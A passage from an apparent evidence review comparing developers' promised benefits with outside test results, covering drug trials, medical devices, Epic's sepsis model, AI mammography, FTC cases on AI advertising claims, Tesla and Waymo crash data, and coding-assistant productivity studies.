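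Estimates made after the fact can be wrong too, and Hahn, Litan and Malik warned of their shortcomings in a review of OMB's draft. In Michigan, the economists chose households at random, which made the counterfactual about as solid as it can be. Most of the OMB cases lack a comparable counterfactual, and two competent analysts could score the same rule differently.

The ratios also leave out harms that nobody projected. The 0.35 ratio for air bags compares the number of drivers' lives saved with the number projected, so it does not count infants killed by air bags in the passenger seat. Midgley's claim likewise did not cover ozone loss.

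These studies are indirect evidence about developers. Regulators made most of the projections for cars and rules, and a government model produced those for insulation. Only the carbon-credit claims in the first table came directly from sellers. They had the worst ratio, though a single market that pays by the projected ton may not be typical. A developer selling a product is in much the same position as an agency defending its own rule, and also has money at stake, so its projected benefits should probably be discounted at least as much. A developer that says safeguards would be ruinously expensive is in the same position as the companies that put sulphur dioxide at $1,500 a ton.

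## Medical promises tested in trials

Drug companies usually have to test what would have happened without their product, while sellers of insulation and carbon credits rarely do. As a result, medicine has the most thoroughly counted record of promises of any field. Scientists and companies publish dated statements of their hopes for a treatment. Researchers then test it in a randomized trial, which assigns patients by chance to the treatment or to a comparison group. The groups differ only by the treatment and chance, so the comparison group shows what would have happened without the treatment. Regulators also keep lists of the drugs they license. With these records, a reviewer can select a set of promises without knowing how they turned out, then count how many came true.

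### From laboratory to licence

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) identified 101 articles, published in six leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983, whose authors clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. It checked how far each finding had come by October 2002.

| Stage reached | Findings |
|---|---|
| Promise published | 101 |
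| At least one randomized trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licence | 5 |
| Extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 |

Researchers tested 27 of the 101 findings in randomized trials, so the promises of the other 74 can't be judged. Nineteen of the 27 had at least one favourable trial, but only five led to a licence. A patient who read about one of these findings in 1980 had about a 5% chance of seeing it licensed within two decades. Findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years seldom did so later.

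Most of these authors were scientists with no product to sell. Findings with an author who worked for a company reached human testing about eight times as fast. The estimate is rough (the plausible range is 3 to 19 times), and it measures speed, so it does not show that the companies' promises were more often true. Companies may have picked better ideas or had the money for trials.

Drugs that reach human testing do slightly better. In phase I, a company looks for a safe dose in a small group. In phase II it looks for signs of benefit, often in a few hundred patients, and in phase III it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in larger randomized trials. Then it applies for a licence. The chance of getting from the first human trial to approval is the product of the four pass rates. An industry analysis of 2011 to 2020 gave

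0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.08,

or about one drug in thirteen. According to CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*, the chance was 9.1% for biologics, which manufacturers make in living cells, and 5.7% for conventional drugs.

Phase III results are a better test of what developers believe than phase I results. Companies know the odds in phase I and do not promise that every drug will work, but by phase III they have seen encouraging results in patients and are staking a great deal of money on a large trial. Even so, about 42% of the drugs in the industry's analysis failed in phase III, so sincere, well-informed developers can be wrong that often.

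Other estimates are broadly similar. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, gathered figures going back to 1963 and found that between 80 and 91% of the drugs entering phase I never reached the market. Several of these researchers belong to groups that oppose animal testing, and a high failure rate helps their case, but the industry's own failure rates are no lower. Filipova and colleagues attribute 77% of failures to safety, efficacy or other biological problems. The rest had commercial or undisclosed causes, so they are weak evidence about whether the drugs worked. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2019) used trial records for more than 21,000 compounds, because companies' databases might contain a biased selection of drugs, and put the overall success rate at about 14%.

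The success rate also varies by disease. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives 19.1% for blood diseases, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. The rate for recent drugs is hard to measure because many are still in trials. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* found that of 261 cancer drugs first tested in American patients between 2007 and 2017, 27 had been approved and 227 were still in development or had an unknown status.

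Clinical trial success rates have fallen in recent years. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* identifies phase II as the hardest stage and reports that phase III results had also worsened. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that the latest annual review found no further change. Small companies that used AI, mostly to design drug molecules, had a 75% success rate in phase I, well above similar companies that did not. In phase II, where a drug must first show that it helps patients, they did no better than the others. The sample was small, and too few of the drugs had finished phase III to compare.

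A licence does not guarantee that doctors will use a drug widely. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* found that only 49% of 190 drugs approved from 2004 to 2011 appeared among the top 3,000 products in their first ten years. Some of the others treat rare diseases and could never have sold widely.

### First results and later ones

Later research can also contradict or weaken the findings of a successful first study. In *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (2005), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis compared clinical studies from 1990 to 2003 that other papers had cited more than 1,000 times with later studies of the same question that were at least comparable in size or better designed. Of the original studies, 45 had concluded that a treatment worked. Later research confirmed 20 of these, contradicted seven, and found a much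 smaller, shorter-lived or more limited benefit for another seven. The other 11 had no comparable follow-up, so 59% of the 34 retested claims held.

These are some of the claims that did not.

| Treatment | First result | Later result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone therapy after menopause | 44% fewer heart-disease events | 29% more | reversed |
| Antibody against blood poisoning | almost half as many deaths | no benefit | fell short |
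| Vitamin E for heart patients | 47% fewer heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths | no benefit | fell short |
| Zidovudine alone for early HIV | 60% less progression in the first year | benefit gone after 18 months | fell short |
| Immediate angioplasty after a heart attack | 58% fewer deaths and repeat attacks | about 30% fewer | fell short |
| Coronary stents | 31% and 42% fewer repeat procedures | about 10% fewer | fell short |

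Later research contradicted or weakened five of the six claims whose first study was not randomized, compared with nine of the 39 that began with a randomized trial. The first hormone result came from following 48,470 nurses, some of whom had chosen to take hormones. Women who choose a preventive treatment tend to be healthier and better off already, which probably accounts for much of the apparent benefit. A later trial that randomly assigned 16,608 women to hormones or a placebo found harm instead of benefit.

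The randomized trials whose findings later research contradicted or weakened also tended to be smaller, with a median of 624 patients, compared with 2,165 for the others. The antibody trial had 200 patients. In a second trial of 2,199 patients, slightly more patients died with the antibody than without it, but the difference was well within chance.

Costa, Neves and Amaral (2022), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004-2018)*, repeated the exercise for a later period and got a better result. Of 89 studies with more than 2,000 citations, 24 had a suitable replication, and 20 of those 24 were successfully replicated (83%). On average, the original studies had not exaggerated the effect.

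Much of the difference comes from the method, although medicine may also have improved in the meantime, since researchers now have to register most trials in advance. Costa and colleagues accepted a replication only if it matched the original in patients, treatment, comparison and type of outcome, so 65 of their 89 studies had no replication. Nearly all their studies were trials, whereas four of the claims that failed in Ioannidis's sample came from observational studies. Among the studies in his sample in which researchers gave the treatment themselves, 67% of the claims held. On the simplest measure, whether a statistically significant benefit stayed significant, the rate was 87% in both samples.

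The four failures to replicate in the newer sample were also fairly mild. The melanoma drug vemurafenib shrank tumours in 81% of patients in its first small trial and in 48% later, so it was much weaker than first suggested but still useful. The cancer drug nivolumab counted as a failure because it did better than in its first trial, with a response rate of 27% instead of 13%.

### New treatments against old ones

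Both studies picked papers because they were famous, and a trial that finds no benefit seldom becomes famous. *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) avoided this bias by using complete series of publicly funded trials, whether or not the results had been published. The series covered 743 trials and nearly 300,000 patients. Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, and this success rate had not changed in half a century. Few did much better. On average, the new treatments reduced the rate of the main bad outcome by 9% and the death rate by 5%.

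The near-even split results partly from medical ethics. Doctors may randomly assign patients to treatments only if they are unsure which is better, so a new drug that was obviously superior or obviously useless would not be tested this way. The figure of just over half therefore applies to promises about which experts disagreed, not to promises in general. The researchers also pooled less than 1% of all randomized trials.

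None of the 743 trials had a commercial sponsor. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of published trials in which new treatments did better in 56% of trials with government or non-profit funding and 74% of those with company funding. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, pooled 75 papers on the question. Trials with company sponsors were 27% more likely to favour the sponsor's product on efficacy and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Raising 56% by 27% gives 71%, close to the 74% in the earlier analysis.

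Lundh and colleagues found that company trials were as good as others at assigning patients fairly and keeping track of them, and better at hiding from patients and doctors who was getting which drug. Poor technique therefore does not explain the gap. However, the conclusions of company papers were about 17% less likely to match their results. A company can also test its drug against a weak competitor, or publish the most favorable of several results.

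A more innocent explanation for some of the gap is that companies may fund only the trials they expect to win. The reviewers concluded that an industry bias exists, but their data cannot show how much of the gap comes from better choice of drugs. Both explanations matter about equally to a reader deciding how much to trust a favourable result, because either way a win for the sponsor was likely before the trial began. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor (92%), as did 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). These percentages are so high partly because the sample contains only heavily cited trials.

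### The heart-rhythm drugs

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the damaged lower chambers. By the 1980s cardiologists knew that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. In a pilot study of 502 patients, two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats in about 80% of those who took them, compared with 37% of those on a placebo. The FDA approved both in the mid-1980s, and many doctors prescribed them to patients who had no symptoms, hoping to prevent sudden death.

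Trials had shown that the drugs reduced extra beats. The reasoning was that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths, but nobody had tested this. The extra beats were a surrogate outcome, something researchers measure in place of the outcome patients care about, usually because it appears sooner. A heart monitor shows within days whether a drug suppresses extra beats, but counting deaths takes thousands of patients and several years.

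In 1987 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test the second step. Every patient first took one of the drugs openly. Only those whose extra beats it suppressed entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to continue the drug or switch to an identical-looking placebo. Because the surrogate had responded in all these patients, they were the group most likely to benefit if the theory was right. The investigators thought harm so unlikely that they originally planned a one-sided statistical test, designed to detect only a benefit.

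The trial's safety monitors stopped the use of both drugs in April 1989. Debra Echt and colleagues published the full results in 1991. Patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| of which from a failure of heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |

Patients on the drugs died at 2.4 times the rate of those on a placebo, or one extra death for every 21 people treated. If the drugs had made no difference, a gap that large would have arisen by chance about once in 10,000 trials. The real harm was probably greater, because the trial left out anyone who died while first trying a drug. A second trial, of a similar drug called moricizine, counted these early deaths. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

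The likely explanation is that these drugs slow the heart's electrical signals. This suppresses extra beats, but in muscle scarred by a heart attack, a slowed signal can circle back and restart the beat again and again, which can be fatal. The extra beats were a sign of damage, and suppressing them did not repair it.

Doctors could hardly have noticed the extra deaths in their own patients. A cardiologist with 20 such patients would have expected 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them. One additional death among people who had already had a heart attack would not have looked suspicious. The drugs did suppress extra beats, as claimed, but they increased deaths instead of saving lives. The journalist Thomas Moore later estimated that drugs of this type had killed tens of thousands of Americans, but that figure depends on guesses about how many people took them and how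 ill they were.

Surrogate outcomes misled researchers in other fields too. Two of the 45 claims in Ioannidis's sample rested on typical surrogates, and both failed. Nitric oxide improved blood oxygen in nine patients whose lungs were failing, but it did not improve survival in five trials with 535 patients. Hormone therapy improved women's blood fats in one trial, but in the trial that counted heart attacks, they were more common among women taking it. Other surrogates have proved sound. Statins lower cholesterol, and trials with well over 100,000 patients have confirmed that cholesterol-lowering treatment also reduces heart disease.

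An improvement in a surrogate measure does not by itself show that a drug will help patients. The drug torcetrapib raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by about 70%. On 30 November 2006 the chief executive of Pfizer, its maker, called it "one of the most important compounds of our generation". Two days later Pfizer abandoned it, because 82 patients taking it had died in a trial of 15,000 people, compared with 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer ran this trial before selling torcetrapib, whereas encainide and flecainide were already on sale when CAST began.

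### Devices

Makers of medical devices have faced much lighter requirements. *NICE medical technologies guidance* explains that a manufacturer could sell a device in Britain if it had a CE mark, the general European sign that a product meets the rules, and had received some scrutiny from the medicines regulator. The manufacturer could then choose whether to submit the device to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on what to use.

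*Assessing the value of innovative medical devices and diagnostics* (Campbell, Campbell and colleagues) examined the 169 devices and diagnostic tests that a NICE committee considered between 2009 and 2015. Their sponsors made 1,260 claims of benefit, an average of 7.5 per product, and supported them with 702 studies, 95 of them randomized trials. Eight products came with no studies. Some companies compared their product with an expensive alternative when most hospitals used a cheaper one, which made the savings look larger.

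The committee selected 74 products for full evaluation. Cautious claims, such as that a product "may" shorten a hospital stay, did better than firm ones. Campbell and colleagues, who worked for NICE or sat on the committee, had expected the opposite. The committee was apparently looking for promising ideas, so a product's selection shows that its claim was plausible, not that it was true.

*Assessment of medical device features in health technology assessment* (Pearson, Andrusjaka and colleagues, 2025) tracked 68 products, with 561 claims between them, through to a final decision by NICE. NICE recommended 46, at least for some patients, and rejected 22. In 86% of the rejections it asked for more research, preferably trials. Only one product was rejected because it did not save money. The usual problem was therefore a lack of proper testing. Products whose claims had direct support from studies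 were more likely to be recommended, but the number and type of studies made no measurable difference.

These figures probably overstate how reliable device makers' claims are in general, because companies volunteered for the process and NICE chose among them. The figures also cover only NICE's recommendations, and nobody has measured whether hospitals that bought the 46 products got the promised benefits.

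DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, began selling a metal-on-metal hip joint in the United States in 2005 without a clinical trial. Regulators did not require one because the joint resembled a device already on sale, and they clear many devices on that ground. The chain of resemblances led back to hips that surgeons had already abandoned. DePuy recalled the joint in 2010, after a British register of hip operations showed that about one in eight patients had needed it replaced within five years.

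ECRI, a non-profit organisation that advises hospitals on what to buy, compared forecasts it had published between 2007 and 2010 with its updates from 2013 and 2014. The forecasts covered proton-beam cancer therapy, three-dimensional mammography, heart valves that doctors insert through a blood vessel, and robot-assisted surgery. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that 15 of the 20 early predictions had proved accurate and that the errors all concerned two of the four technologies. ECRI had nothing to gain from the sale of these devices, but its 75% is a weak benchmark for disinterested experts because it scored itself, against its own later opinions, on four technologies that it had chosen. Twenty predictions are also too few to distinguish a true accuracy of 55% from one of 85%. ECRI's president said he was surprised that so few forecasters check their own work.

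### What compulsory trials change

Before 1962 American drug companies had to show that a drug was safe, but not that it worked. A law passed that year required proof of efficacy, and the FDA then had the National Academy of Sciences review the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 the agency had judged 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with the rest undecided. Companies had been selling nearly a third of these medicines with claims of benefit that were false or lacked good evidence.

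Compulsory trials make the claims that reach the market more reliable mainly by removing false ones. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 drugs entering trials work. A typical large trial has about a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works and a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring one that does not. After one trial, 90 working drugs and about 23 useless ones would pass, so 80% of the drugs on the market would work. The FDA has traditionally asked for two trials. After the second, 81 working drugs and perhaps one useless one would remain, so about 99% would work. However, 19 useful drugs would never reach patients.

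This can happen without developers becoming more accurate. Their beliefs at the start of human testing prove true perhaps one time in ten, whatever the law requires, but the law stops them from selling products based on those beliefs. The calculation also assumes that the trials measure what patients care about. Encainide and flecainide would have passed repeated trials that counted only extra heartbeats.

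Trials are much weaker evidence that a drug is safe, because many harms are rare or appear late. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, since about 5% of trials that size would see no cases at that rate (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Among a million users, about a thousand would then have the side effect. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By 2017, 71 of them (32%) had been withdrawn or had received a new boxed warning or safety announcement. Only three were withdrawn for safety reasons, so in most cases regulators still thought the drug did more good than harm, though it was less safe than its original label had implied.

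## AI products tested outside the company that made them

Most companies that sell software to warn of sepsis or steer a car don't have to show that it works in a randomized trial before selling it. The first fair test of their claims therefore tends to come after the sale, from a hospital, an insurer or a regulator. Statisticians call it external validation when people who did not build a product test it on new data. The AI products below each do one narrow job, and most came with a claim specific enough to check.

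### Epic's sepsis warnings

Sepsis is the body's runaway response to an infection, and delaying treatment makes death more likely. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software to many American hospitals, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would get 0.5.

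In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and measured an AUC of 0.63. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 at other hospitals. One suspected cause is that the model counted antibiotic orders among its warning signs. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model's alerts partly reflected the doctor's judgment.

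Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed these criticisms and that each hospital could tune to its own patients. The company put its accuracy at 0.83 to 0.86. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, based on the scores it produced in live use.

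| Health system | AUROC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases too early for a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 20% | 20% |

Epic's second claim held up. The new version also scored higher than the old one at every site. The old version's scores on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

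Between 74% and 87% of the patients the alarm flagged did not have sepsis. The researchers set the alarm at each hospital to catch 60% of cases. Of every 1,000 Michigan patients in the test, 41 developed sepsis, and the alarm caught 25 of them. It also went off for 17% of the 959 who did not, which is 163 people. So 25 of 188 alarms were right, or 13%. If alerts are counted by individual score instead of by patient, a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours.

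On Epic's advice, the test ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was ready, and so excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. If those patients are counted as missed, the share of all sepsis cases caught falls from 60% to between 42% and 54%. AUROC does not show this drop, and the study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version, four years after Michigan published its result.

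### Software that reads mammograms

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Companies market AI as a way to find more cancers with less reading. In the MASAI trial, ScreenPoint Medical's program Transpara scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read only those with the highest scores. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

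*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, gives the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened in 2021 and 2022, to AI-supported or usual mammography screening. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, as epocrates reports, so AI did not increase the rate of false alarms. Earlier papers from the trial reported that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. The Swedish government and cancer charities funded the trial.

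The trial mainly measured interval cancers, which are found between two screenings because the first missed them or because they grew quickly. According to HealthDay (2026), the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. The trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse than two radiologists, and it did.

ScreenPoint also highlighted a 12% cut in interval cancers, according to Femtech Insider. With counts this small, the true effect could be anything from about 35% fewer to 18% more. The claims about detection and workload held up, but the 12% is an optimistic reading of a difference of eleven cancers. It is also too early to say whether fewer women will die, since some of the additional cancers detected might never have caused harm.

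### Cleared devices without trials

Few medical AI products have had a test like MASAI. One paper's title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, fairly summarizes the situation in the United States. Most of these products reached the market the way DePuy's metal hip did, by resembling a device already on sale, and some of those earlier devices had no rigorous trial either. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* cites a review that found public reports of a clinical performance study for only about half of approved AI devices.

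Recalls are a rough measure of how well AI medical devices work after clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched 950 cleared devices to the government's recall database as of November 2024. Sixty, about 6%, had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common reason, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

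The other 94% don't necessarily work as advertised, because a recall happens after somebody notices a fault and reports it. A program that misses a few more tumours than its maker promised doesn't visibly break down, so a single hospital would struggle to spot the problem, just as cardiologists failed to spot the extra deaths among patients taking encainide.

### Accuracy figures in advertisements

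Outside medicine, nobody has to clear an AI product before it is sold. Buyers' main protection in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that advertise claims without adequate evidence.

Evolv Technologies sells AI scanners that screen people for weapons as they walk through, and more than 800 American schools had them. According to the FTC, the company claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a student carried a seven-inch knife past one and stabbed another student with it. After the school raised the sensitivity, half of the alarms were false. In 2023 Evolv offered customers a setting meant to catch more knives, but contradicted all three claims by warning that it would still miss some, would raise more false alarms and might need more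 staff.

New York City publicly tested the AI weapons scanners at 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. In 2,749 scans, they found 12 knives and no guns, and raised 118 false alarms. A stadium might accept that rate of about one false alarm in 23 scans, but a subway station has far more passengers than officers to search them.

IntelliVision, which makes face-recognition software, advertised that its software had no racial or gender bias and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC pointed to tests by NIST, the US government's standards institute, in which the company's algorithms did not rank in the top 100 and made errors at different rates depending on a person's sex and region of birth. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

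Workado sold a tool for detecting text written by AI and advertised it as 98% accurate. Independent testing found it 53% accurate on general writing, and guessing would score 50% if people wrote half of the test passages. The FTC said the model behind the tool was trained to classify only academic writing, so the product might have done better on student essays, but the advertised claim was not limited to them. In a similar case in January 2025, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over its claim that an AI tool could make any website meet the accessibility guidelines for disabled users.

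The companies settled, which does not establish that the allegations are true. The cases also can't be used to estimate a base rate, because the agency pursues claims it already believes are false. A list of its cases is therefore as one-sided as *Late lessons from early warnings*. The cases do show how little testing some sellers had done before they published a number.

### Tesla's crash comparisons

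The best-known early safety figure for a driver-assistance system came from a regulator, NHTSA. In January 2017 it closed an investigation into a fatal crash and reported that crashes in Tesla cars had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla quoted the figure for more than a year, but in 2018 NHTSA said it had not assessed whether Autosteer worked.

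Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm, sued for the data and published its analysis in 2019. Mileage records were incomplete for most of the roughly 44,000 cars, so the agency had counted crashes from before Autosteer was installed without counting all the miles driven. The claim that Autosteer reduced crashes was therefore untested. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59%. That figure doesn't prove that Autosteer was dangerous, because those cars may have been unusual and nobody knew when drivers had switched the feature on.

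Tesla has published its own safety comparisons since 2018. They have three recurring problems, which apply to any claim that a car is safer than a human driver.

The first is road mix. Electrek (2025) points out that drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, while the national average that Tesla set beside it covers every kind of road. In Tesla's own baseline figures, the average American car has one major collision per 1.5 million highway miles and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. If ordinary drivers did a third of their miles on highways, they would have a major collision about every 650,000 miles. A system that prevented no collisions but covered 90% of its miles on highways would have one about every 1.25 million miles and would look almost twice as safe.

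In November 2025 Tesla published figures for its more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives on ordinary streets but still needs an attentive human. This time it separated highways from other roads, though it did not clearly define the difference. The other two problems remained, and *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) examines them in detail.

Drivers and cars differ too. The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety equipment that every new car has. Tesla reported one major collision per 8.9 million highway miles with the system on, which is 5.9 times as far as the average car goes between major collisions. Teslas that people drove themselves, with ordinary features such as automatic braking working, went about 5 million miles, which reduces the advantage to 1.8 times. Even that probably overstates the system's benefit, because drivers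 tend to use it on easier stretches of road, and it can switch itself off in conditions such as sun glare.

The last problem is how Tesla defines a crash. In June 2026 two US senators complained to NHTSA about Tesla's claims that the system was "10x safer" than a human and had "85% less crashes". Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), draws on a Reuters investigation. Tesla counted its own crashes only when an airbag went off, but its figure for other cars came from crashes in which a car was towed, which include many milder ones. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* reports that this method inflated the result about threefold. If so, 85% fewer crashes becomes about 55% fewer, and the comparison is still with much older cars. Tesla also leaves out a crash if the driver took over more than five seconds earlier, whereas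 the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A crash violent enough to destroy the car's transmitter may never reach Tesla's records.

Koopman concluded that a fair comparison might show the system to be "more dangerous. Or not." That seems right, so the verdict is again "untested". Tesla could settle the matter, but it redacts crash report details that other companies make public.

A clean test record can be uninformative. Tesla's *Article 39* page, written for European regulators, reports more than 793,000 test miles in eight countries without a collision caused by its driving system. At Tesla's baseline rates for American drivers, ordinary cars would have a 21% chance of covering that distance without a major collision on city streets and a 59% chance on highways.

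Tesla's critics have also compared crashes that are defined differently, but in a way that makes the company look worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis crash about four times as often as human drivers, by the company's own metrics. The true ratio is probably lower, because operators of driverless cars have to report small bumps that most people would never mention. The fleet was also very small, so the ratio is uncertain.

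### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis. In 2021 it published a kind of forecast based on reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its engineers simulated the crashes with their software replacing one driver at a time. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. In nearly all the crashes it could not change, another car hit its car from behind.

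Real crashes have followed that pattern. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company compares these cars with human drivers on non-freeway roads in the same areas.

| Crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | 80 | 82% |
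| Any injury | about 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up almost half of the remaining total.

These are the company's own figures, so the "expected" column needs scrutiny. Human drivers fail to report about a third of their injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and shows an 82% reduction. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the busier districts where its taxis work, which is reasonable but makes San Francisco's drivers look more than three times as dangerous as Phoenix's. It cannot adjust for the time of day.

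The results have also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites Waymo's first peer-reviewed comparison, which found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Waymo's taxis are newer than the average car, which could explain part of the difference, but a study with the insurer Swiss Re compared them with recent models driven by people. Over 25 million miles, it found 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

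Until last summer, Waymo was involved in all of this work. The transport researcher David Zipper, quoted in Fortune (2026), wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was safer than an equivalent trip with a human driver. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside body funded by American insurers, published *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS started from the crash reports that every operator must file with the government. It removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported 22% of the rest to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same places.

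Human drivers would have had about 200 crashes. Allowing for chance, the 68% reduction could be from roughly 59% to 75%. IIHS's judgement about which crashes counted is a bigger source of doubt, but IIHS would have had to wrongly exclude more than 130 Waymo crashes to erase the difference. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven little.

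Waymo's claim that its cars crash less often than human drivers on the roads the service uses has held up. The claim does not extend to snow, in which the service has hardly driven. Deaths are too rare to judge separately, since American drivers average only slightly more than one death per 100 million miles. Crash rates also leave out other kinds of trouble. The senators' letter cites a report that five Waymo cars blocked first responders during a shooting in Texas, and in December 2025 the company recalled its software after cars drove past stopped school buses.

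### Coding assistants

GitHub, which is owned by Microsoft, advertised that its coding assistant Copilot makes programmers 55% faster. The number came from a 2022 experiment in which researchers, several of them from GitHub and Microsoft, asked 95 programmers to write a small web server from scratch and gave Copilot to a random half of them. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161.

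In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested AI tools with 16 experienced programmers. They listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, but the tools they used made them 19% slower, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Dubach (2026) calls this 39-point difference a perception gap.

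The tools improved quickly, and METR began repeating the experiment in August 2025. METR (2026) reports that ten of the original programmers now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones 4% faster. Both differences could be due to chance. A larger problem is that 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people too. AI likely saves the most time on the missing tasks, so the true gain is probably larger than measured.

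It is unclear how much larger the speed-up is. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) filled gaps in the data with assumptions chosen to favour AI and got a speed-up of about 20%. Company surveys give much higher figures. O'Reilly reports that Anthropic's staff put their own gain at 50%, but METR's programmers had shown that such estimates can be poor.

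Writing code is also only 25 to 35% of the work of producing software, according to Dubach, so a tool that doubled coding speed would cut the total time by only about 13 to 18% if everything else took as long as before. Customers who expect twice as much software will therefore be disappointed, even though the seller's promise of faster coding may well be accurate.

### Who was able to check

| Claim | Outside result | Verdict | What the testers had |
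|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model, accuracy 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 | fell short | a hospital's own records |
| Epic's second model, 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 | held | four health systems' records |
| AI-supported mammography, more cancers found with less reading | 29% more, 44% less | held | a publicly funded randomized trial |
| Evolv, detects all weapons | missed a knife | fell short | reports from schools |
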